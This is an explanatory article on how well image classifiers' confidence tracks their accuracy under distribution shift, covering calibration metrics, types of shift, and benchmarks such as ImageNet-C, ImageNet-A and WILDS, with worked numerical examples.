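# Uncertainty estimation and robustness to distribution shift in deployed vision systems: approaches and benchmarks

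## What a vision model's confidence means and how its inputs can shift

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes and gives a probability for that choice, called the model's confidence. Hospitals use classifiers to flag mammograms, and robotaxi companies use related programs to find pedestrians. The confidence often determines whether a radiologist takes over the case or the car slows down. Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that tries to make this number, or some other score from the network, a fair guide to how often the model is wrong. Engineers usually tune and check the number on in-distribution data, which are images from the same distribution as the training set, but then run the model on images from a different distribution. Any difference between the training distribution and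 the one in use is called a distribution shift.

### From pixels to a confidence

Take a classifier with three classes, dog, wolf and fox, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The network receives 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. Its layers turn these into a much shorter list of numbers, the features, in which pictures of similar things tend to lie close together. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. Suppose they come out as 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 1 for fox. The softmax function turns K logits z₁ to z_K into K probabilities:

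$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Exponentiation makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Here the results are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the model predicts dog with 84.4% confidence.

So the outputs are valid probabilities mathematically, but the formula doesn't ensure that the confidence matches how often similar predictions are right. Doubling all three logits keeps dog as the top class but raises its confidence to 98%. Doubling the logits for every image would leave accuracy unchanged. And because the three outputs must sum to one, the model also divides 100% among dog, wolf and fox when given a photograph of a tractor.

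Training gives a network's confidence some connection to real frequencies, because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, is lowest in expectation when the outputs equal the true conditional probabilities. A network trained on a finite set of images can still become overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, raising its confidence can still lower the loss. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of a 5-layer network of 1990s design closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. During one training run, the large network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while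 its probabilities on the test images got worse, as measured by log loss.

That result is from 2017, and some newer models are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, with a gap of 0.038. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a model's accuracy how far to trust its confidence, or whether to adjust that confidence up or down.

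### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo and colleagues write this, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, as

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration describes groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee that a model classifies any single photograph correctly. A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a screening clinic where 1% of women have cancer, a program that outputs "healthy, 99%" for every mammogram is perfectly calibrated but finds no cancers. Researchers therefore also use scores that reward distinguishing between cases.

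The probability in the formula is over the joint distribution of images and labels, so calibration is a property of a model together with a stream of images. If the same network receives a different stream, the left-hand side changes. Good calibration in the laboratory therefore does not guarantee good calibration at a new hospital.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A vision model's confidence can be low because the data is ambiguous or because the model hasn't learned enough. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. For example, a handwritten digit may be so blurred that it could be a 1 or a 7. Careful people would disagree about the label, and another million training digits would not settle it. Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, lists blur, low resolution, occlusion and bad weather among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. The second kind is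 called epistemic. An animal classifier may be uncertain about a sharp photograph of an okapi because its training set contained none, even though a zoologist would have no doubt. Training on labeled okapi photographs would remove this uncertainty.

The most common way to put numbers on the two starts from several networks, or several plausible settings of one network's weights. Write H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the separate entropies, and the epistemic part is what remains:

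$$\underbrace{H[\text{average prediction}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H[\text{each prediction}]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose two networks each give the blurred digit 50% for 1 and 50% for 7. Their predictions are identical, so the remainder is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Now suppose that for the okapi one network outputs 100% horse and the other 100% zebra. The average is again 50/50, but each network's own entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The averaged confidence is 50% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. In a worse case, both networks output 100% horse for the okapi, and the aleatoric and epistemic terms are both zero.

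Researchers dispute how well this split holds up. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least four things: a model's predictive uncertainty, how far more data would reduce it, how well the model performs, and how scattered the data are. They argue that the formula above only estimates the reducible part, and can estimate it badly. They also criticize as misleading the common claim that aleatoric uncertainty stays the same on unfamiliar inputs while epistemic uncertainty rises. *Position* (2026) collects three studies that support this criticism, in which aleatoric scores detected OOD inputs (images of classes the model does not know) better than epistemic scores did. A plausible reason is that a network given an unfamiliar image often spreads its own probabilities across classes,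 and the formula counts that spread as aleatoric.

The word "reducible" is ambiguous unless one says what would reduce the uncertainty. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a factory camera positioned so that dust and an impurity look the same. More labelled pictures from that angle will not help, but a person can turn the part over and look again. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a stronger version by constructing a problem whose uncertainty is not aleatoric by the entropy formula. No amount of data from the deployment distribution removes that uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind does. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes stating whether more images, a better sensor, or a richer model would reduce the uncertainty. With that qualification, "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain a handy way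 to ask whether more training pictures would help.

### How images in use depart from training images

The joint distribution of an image x and its label y can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so the images look different but the correct label for any given image stays the same. The usual example is a new scanner. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British screening cases. The system flagged 6.3% of women to be called back for further tests on images from an older scanner, and 10.9% on images from a newer scanner by the same manufacturer. The direction of such errors is hard to predict. In *Simulating mismatch between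 calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, setting a system's threshold on one mix of scanner makers and applying it to another changed the cancer detection rate by between −32% and +33%.

Strictly, a scanner change only approximates covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, and a new scanner as a change in how anatomy is converted to pixels. If the new scanner shows healthy tissue at a brightness the old one produced only for dense tissue, the same pixels should be read differently, so p(y|x) changes along with p(x).

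Label shift changes p(y), the frequency of each class, but leaves p(x|y), what each class looks like, unchanged. It occurs when software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is moved between places with different disease rates. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* lists prevalence among the changes that can substantially alter performance after deployment. Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If 10% of those X-rayed at one site have tuberculosis, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 69% chance of having it. If only 1% have it at a second site, the chance is 17%. A model that learned to output 69% at the first site would be badly overconfident at the second. If the new rate is known, the output can easily be corrected by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency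 to its old one, then rescaling the results to sum to one. In practice, p(x|y) rarely stays exactly fixed, because a screening programme finds milder cases than the obvious ones that fill many development datasets.

Sometimes the rule for labelling changes, so p(y|x) differs even where p(x) is the same. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from biopsies on the Gleason scale, and *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a test of a biopsy-reading system, records revisions of the criteria in 2005, 2014 and 2019. A model trained on labels from before a revision keeps applying the old rule. Grading can also drift substantially without a formal revision. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, describes 454 biopsies that pathologists graded Gleason 6 in 1990–92. A specialist who re-read the same biopsies in 2002–04 moved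 171, or 38%, to a higher grade, though part of that gap may reflect the specialist rather than the decade. Castro and colleagues see no general fix short of adjusting the labels or redoing some of them, because the images alone don't show the change.

The true class of an OOD input is not one the model was trained to predict. In the notation above, y lies outside the list 1 to K, so no class the softmax can predict is correct. Some papers call any shifted image OOD, but Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) separate the two in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, with good reason. A shifted image of a dog still has a correct answer on the list, so one can measure accuracy on such images.

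For driving systems, the concern is an object missing from the model's list of classes. *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles* (CBS News) reports that Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis in May 2025, after the US road-safety regulator had cited 16 reports of collisions with gates, chains and similar objects. A list of classes might lack a chain across a driveway, but the collisions do not prove that Waymo's did, because detecting a known object too late can also cause a collision. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports a recall by another robotaxi company that July. Smoke is harder to classify because a car seen through it is a shifted image of a known class, while the smoke itself may belong to no class.

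In practice, these changes often occur together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight tasks with realistic shifts, and in four of them the class frequencies changed along with the scanner, location, population or image type. A 2019 skin-lesion competition combined changed conditions with unknown classes. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best entry's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on a more varied set, and that diagnoses absent from the training set were especially hard.

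### Staying accurate and noticing errors

Engineers want a model under shift to be robust, meaning its accuracy stays high, and to have good uncertainty estimates, meaning its confidence falls when its accuracy does. People often conflate these properties, but a model can have either without the other. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on a new camera is robust, but if it is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, its confidence can't be used to detect those errors. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% and its confidence drops to match, it is fragile but still calibrated.

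A model can still rank cases well after the meaning of its scores has changed, as happened in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently beside human readers at two London services. The chance that a random cancer scored higher than a random healthy breast was 0.98, as in the older data. But the team had used images from 2016 to set the threshold for recalling women, and by 2023 the scores had drifted. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and the team had to reset the threshold within weeks.

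Ovadia and colleagues rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits by increasing amounts, and all the methods they tried lost accuracy. One method learns a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. It was the least accurate on unaltered digits but gave the best probabilities on heavily distorted ones, because it was confidently wrong much less often. A hospital that can pass doubtful scans to a radiologist may prefer such a model, but accuracy matters more in a fast-moving car with nobody to take over.

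Five families of method pursue one or both aims:

- Ensembles average the predictions of several networks and read disagreement among them as uncertainty.
- Recalibration leaves the network alone and corrects its outputs, in the simplest case by dividing every logit by one number fitted on held-out images.
- Single-pass scores use one run of one network to estimate, from its logits or features, how unlike the training images an input is.
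- Prediction sets replace the single answer with a list of classes, long enough to contain the true label at a chosen rate such as 90%, provided that new images resemble those that fixed the length.
- Adaptation updates the model itself with unlabelled images from the new setting, mainly to win back accuracy.

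## How uncertainty estimates are measured

Researchers check whether a model's confidence is a reliable guide to its errors by running the model on labeled images and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. Suppose a classifier gives only two confidence values, 0.9 and 0.6. On 100 clear photographs, it gives 0.9 to 60 and gets 54 of them right, and gives 0.6 to the other 40 and gets 24 right. On 100 foggy photographs, it gives 0.9 to 50 and gets 30 of them right, and gives 0.6 to the other 50 and gets 20 right. Its accuracy falls from 78% to 50%, but its average confidence falls only from 78% to 75%.

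### The gap between confidence and accuracy

The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE). One groups the N predictions into B bins by confidence, takes the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images n_b:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

On the clear photographs, accuracy equals confidence in both bins (54/60 = 0.9 and 24/40 = 0.6), so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. On the foggy photographs, the accuracies are 0.6 and 0.4, which are 0.3 and 0.2 below the confidences. Each bin holds half the foggy photographs, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

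Because of the absolute value, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed calibration gap does:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25 for the foggy photographs, where a positive value means overconfidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the signed gap for 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. Almost all became more overconfident as the pictures got worse. The signed gap can mislead on its own because errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that is overconfident by 0.2 on half its images and underconfident by 0.2 on the rest has a signed gap of zero and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2.

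Ovadia and colleagues point out that any model can achieve an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 by returning the overall class frequencies for every image. For example, if 99% of mammograms are healthy, a screening program that outputs "healthy, 99%" for every mammogram has an ECE of 0. ECE in its usual form also covers only the predicted class. If a model correctly assigns 60% to dog but assigns the other 40% to wolf instead of fox, its ECE is unaffected by the mistake.

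### Bins and small test sets

Wide bins can hide errors. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), a model gives half its cases a probability of 25% and half 75%, when the true probability is always 50%. Every prediction is off by 25 points, but a single bin holding all of them has an average prediction of 50% and a measured error of zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it.

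With limited data, narrow bins make ECE too high. A bin with ten images at 70% confidence will often contain six or eight correct answers by chance instead of seven, and ECE counts a difference in either direction as miscalibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates the size of this bias when the gaps are squared instead of taken as absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, K equal bins and n test images, the expected result is about K/(6n) instead of zero.

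Small test sets inflate measured calibration error, which can distort comparisons between familiar and shifted data because the shifted test set is often much smaller. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled scans from its old scanner and 200 from a new one. With 15 bins, the formula gives a perfectly calibrated model a typical gap (the square root of the expected result) of 1.6 percentage points on the old scanner and 11 on the new one. The hospital could wrongly conclude that the new scanner had worsened the model's calibration. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 200 of the old scans and compute the error on each sample.

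Simulations with more realistic confidences show the same problem. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated predictions with the statistics of common image classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error. The standard estimate, which uses 15 bins of equal width, was most inflated for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of images reduced this bias, since image classifiers often give most images very high confidence and leave the lower equal-width bins almost empty. In a separate simulation of detecting miscalibration, fewer than 500 images reliably revealed only errors above 10 points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 images.

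Newer estimators avoid fixed bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by confidence, subtract each one's confidence from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), multiply that difference by its neighbour's, and average the products. Chance errors in two neighbours are independent, so their products average to zero. A shared bias remains, so if both predictions are 0.3 too confident, the product averages 0.09. They tested the method on simulations and on classifiers of product reviews, where it came closer to the true error than binning did. But they show that no estimator works for every model, however large the test set, because accuracy could in principle jump up and down between neighbouring confidence values.

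*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to the model's confidences on four fifths of the test set and measuring how much it helps on the remaining fifth. A poor correction helps less than the best one would, so the estimate is too low on average. The method was tested on real classifiers of tabular data, with labels redrawn from known probabilities. For two-class problems, most estimators that reused the same test points were too high in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for versions of the new method. The method can also split calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts.

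It is less clear how often this bias leads people to choose the wrong model. In Roelofs and colleagues' study, choosing a correction method by standard ECE gave the same result as choosing by a more careful estimate for only 3 of 10 image classifiers, compared with 7 for a version of ECE with a flexible number of bins. But Berta and colleagues found that estimators that reuse the test points ranked two-class models by calibration error more accurately. An equal bias across models would not change their order, but the bias grows as calibration improves, so a small difference in ECE between two well-calibrated models is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

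### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score that is best in expectation when a model reports the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, with y_ik equal to 1 for the correct class of image i and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. A classifier that gives a photograph 84.4% dog, 11.4% wolf and 4.2% fox scores 0.04 if the animal is a dog and 1.50 if it is a wolf. Some papers, including one by Ovadia and colleagues, also divide by the number of classes, which makes scores on a 1,000-class problem a thousand times smaller, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

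A simpler version compares the confidence c with whether the answer was right. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected squared error is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when c equals q. Averaging over a test set, with "acc" for overall accuracy and all predictions in a bin sharing one confidence, gives the standard decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

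Reliability is the calibration error with squared gaps, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the model separates easy images from hard ones. Uncertainty here means the variability of the outcomes and does not depend on the model's confidences. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which gives 0 − 0.022 + 0.172 = 0.150 for the clear photographs and 0.065 − 0.010 + 0.250 = 0.305 for the foggy ones. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.065 of the 0.155 increase, and most of the rest comes from lower accuracy. A worse Brier score on shifted images therefore does not prove that calibration has got worse.

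The negative log-likelihood uses only the probability given to the correct class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

The log-likelihood score for the same animal photograph is 0.17 if it shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a wolf, where lower is better. The score has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled test photographs can dominate the average. A photograph whose correct class is given a probability of 0.0001 scores 9.2, as much as 54 dog photographs given an 84.4% probability of being dogs. This sensitivity helps when rare events matter. If 1% of women screened have cancer, a program that gives every woman a 1% chance has a two-outcome Brier score of 0.0099, barely better than the 0.0100 for a program that gives every woman a 0% chance. Their log-likelihood scores are 0.056 and infinity.

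### Level and ranking

On the foggy images, the model's confidences are too high. It is right 60% of the time on the half where its confidence is 0.9, and 40% of the time on the half where its confidence is 0.6. The order of the confidences is still informative, because the model is right more often when it is more confident. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.4 corrects the confidences without changing their order. The table gives the scores before and after this correction, with the Brier score and log-likelihood computed on whether each answer was right.

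| Score | Clear | Foggy | Foggy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 50% | 50% |
| Signed gap | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.305 | 0.240 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, right against wrong | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Area under the risk curve | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

In this setting, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5. For the foggy photographs, the right answer has higher confidence in 36% of pairs and ties in 48%, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60. AUROC also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as an image's distance from the training images. Proper scoring rules do not, which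 is one reason *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues against mixing error detection with calibration. However, AUROC does not measure how often a model is wrong, so a model that is wrong half the time can still score 1.

Selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold τ and defers the rest, puts the ranking to work. Its two basic quantities are the answer rate, which most papers call coverage (a word kept here for prediction sets), and the selective risk, the error rate among the answers given:

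$$\text{answer rate}(\tau) = P(c \ge \tau), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge \tau)$$

On the foggy photographs, answering every time gives a risk of 50%. Answering only when confidence is 0.9 lowers the risk to 40%, with an answer rate of 50%. Plotting risk against answer rate for every threshold produces a curve, and the area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, where lower is better.

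Higher accuracy also lowers this area, because every curve must end at the model's overall error rate when the model answers everything. Suppose a new score ranked the foggy photographs perfectly, with all 50 right answers ahead of the wrong ones. The risk would stay at zero up to an answer rate of 50% and then climb to 50%, for an area of 0.15. The clear photographs have a smaller area, 0.13, despite their mediocre ranking.

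Some researchers subtract the area under a perfect ranking's risk-coverage curve to obtain the "excess" area, but this still depends on accuracy. For a model with accuracy a and a random confidence score, the excess is −a ln a, which is largest at an accuracy of 37% and shrinks below that. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell to 15% at the third of five levels of sensor noise and 8% at the fifth. The excess area rose until the second level and then fell, which looks like an improvement even though accuracy was still falling.

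Confident errors also weigh heavily in the ordinary area. If the most confident answer of all is wrong, the curve starts at a risk of 100%, and the error inflates the risk while few answers share the denominator. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where one method had both higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse area. A few confident errors were responsible, and the photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabelled. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by all images instead of only the answered ones. The area under their curve is

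$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

which always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. It comes to 0.074 for the clear photographs and 0.225 for the foggy ones.

### Choosing what to report

The choice of score often changes which method ranks best. When Traub and colleagues replaced the usual area under the risk-coverage curve with their own measure, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared methods on ImageNet and found a single ordinary network highly competitive at selective prediction, but several methods, including an ensemble of networks, clearly beat it at separating familiar images from OOD ones. A method can also improve one score while worsening another. Lehmann and colleagues found that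 under heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, made ECE worse but improved the log-likelihood. The disagreement was milder in the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, who report both ECE and the Brier score. Without correction after training, the same training method was best by ECE on seven of eight shifted datasets and by Brier score on six.

A study of shifted data should report accuracy, the signed gap, ECE (with its binning and the number of test images), a proper score, and AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. It should report these separately for familiar data and for each kind or strength of shift. Pooling the clear and foggy photographs gives an ECE of 0.125, which describes neither set.

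An evaluation should also report the risk (the error rate among answered images) and the answer rate at a confidence threshold fixed in advance on familiar images. AUROC and the risk curve depend only on how confidences are ranked within a test set, so they do not show what happens when confidences rise or fall overall but the threshold stays fixed. For example, someone who sets a threshold of 0.8 using clear photographs might expect the system to answer 60% of images with a 10% error rate. In fog, the system might still answer half the images at that threshold but get 40% of those answers wrong.

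## The benchmarks and how each one creates a shift

A shift benchmark provides labelled test images that differ from the training set in a known way, so that researchers can measure how a model's confidence behaves under shift. It also specifies which images may be used for training. Most benchmarks for image classification build on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for testing. Some benchmarks damage the test photographs with software, some contain new pictures of the same classes, and others split data by the hospital, camera or region it came from.

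| Test set | Images | Classes | How they differ from the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000, each in 75 versions | 10 | Software adds noise, blur, weather or digital damage |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 versions | 1,000 | The same kinds of damage |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected by the original procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
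| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that one type of network got wrong |

### Damage added by software

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019). Three are noise, four are blur, four imitate weather or lighting, and four are digital, such as heavy JPEG compression. Each kind comes in five severities, which gives 75 versions of every photograph. They made CIFAR-10-C the same way. They also supplied one extra kind of corruption per category, so papers average over different sets. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) used all 19.

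Under the standard protocol, engineers train on clean photographs and don't train on the benchmark's own corruptions. The original score compares the model's error rate E with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, for each corruption c over the five severities s:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption. ResNet-50, for years the usual reference network, scored 77%. On clean photographs it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so much of the progress on clean photographs had not carried over to damaged ones.

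Mean corruption error ignores confidence, so most researchers evaluating uncertainty follow the method of Ovadia and colleagues, who trained their models and fitted any confidence corrections on clean images only. They computed accuracy and ECE separately for each of 80 combinations of corruption type and severity, and plotted the quartiles and extremes at each severity. These plots separate mild shifts from severe ones and show the results for the worst corruption, which an average would hide.

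The main advantage of this design is that the scene, object and label stay the same, so any change in accuracy or confidence must come from the damage. This control weakens at high severity, because the software keeps the original label even when the damage hides the object. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested street scenes only at severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. ImageNet-C also weights all 15 kinds of damage equally, whereas a real camera might face fog every week and never face frosted glass, so an average ECE on ImageNet-C does not predict the ECE of any particular camera.

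A fixed list of corruptions also encourages researchers to develop methods that suit those corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because they altered training images in ways similar to the benchmark's corruptions. One way to check for this is to test on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten further corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals.

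### New pictures of the same classes

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period, gave crowdworkers the original instructions, and drew 10,000 images from those that passed. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

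Sampling error can't explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, since it is only about one point with 10,000 images. Nor can a decade of tuning models on the same test photographs, which should have made later models lose more than early ones. Later models lost slightly less, because each point gained on the old test set brought about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. A later re-analysis attributed most of the drop to statistical bias in how they selected images, and put the remainder at 3.6 points. ImageNet-V2 shows how much a score depends on small choices in collecting data, but nobody can identify a specific property of the images that changed.

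Other sets change something visible. The original ImageNet instructions asked for photographs only, but for ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected images that were not ordinary photographs, as described in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowdworkers pick out the images that really showed lighthouses, and had graduate students check the results. ResNet-50's error rose from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes to 63.9% on ImageNet-R. Comparing on the same classes matters because choosing among 200 classes is easier than among 1,000. ImageNet-R also includes some of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two sets are not fully independent.

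ObjectNet creates a shift through how its photographs were taken. Crowdworkers supplied the images under controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. For example, a chair might lie on its side or a pan might sit on a bed. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and comparisons use only those.

### What a low score on ImageNet-A means

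Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by removing photographs that ResNet-50 could classify. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 photographs. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear, which reduced the number to 1,452, and chose 80 clear pictures from these by hand.

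ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero by construction. Other networks failed too, because networks of that period shared many weaknesses. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, got about 2% right, while the team estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Weaker models scored near the chance level of 0.5%. Beyond the bend, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A low score therefore means that a model shares ResNet-50's weaknesses. A high-scoring model has lost them, but the same filter applied to that model would probably turn up new failures.

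The filter also distorts measured calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model classifies 100 photographs at 70% confidence and gets 70 right. A test set containing only the 30 errors would show 0% accuracy at 70% confidence, even though the model wasn't overconfident on the full set. ImageNet-A can be used to compare models' confidence on hard cases, but a model's expected calibration error (ECE) on it doesn't estimate how overconfident the model would be on naturally difficult pictures.

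### Shifts found in the field

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts arose when people gathered the data. Its Camelyon17 task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital absent from training. Laboratories stain tissue differently, so the colours change. iWildCam has 182 classes of animals photographed by automatic cameras. The test cameras are in new places, so the background, lighting and mix of species all change at once. Roschewitz and colleagues list staining as the only shift in Camelyon17, and geography and class frequency as the shifts in iWildCam.

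Living17 and Entity30 create a subpopulation shift by regrouping ImageNet's classes into 17 and 30 broader ones. The training set might illustrate a broad class with some species or breeds and the test set with others. DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick drawings. Roschewitz and colleagues trained on the photographs and tested on the other styles, which also have different class frequencies.

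Field data comes closest to what a deployed model encounters, but when several things change at once, it is hard to tell which of them increased the model's error. The ImageNet-R paper tried to separate the causes with StreetView StoreFronts, a set of shop-front images covering 20 types of business. Models were trained on 200,000 images taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested on four sets of 10,000 images that each changed only the year, the country or the camera. Error roughly doubled on shops in France, while the year and the camera made less difference. The images could be kept for only 30 days, which limited how many methods could be tested.

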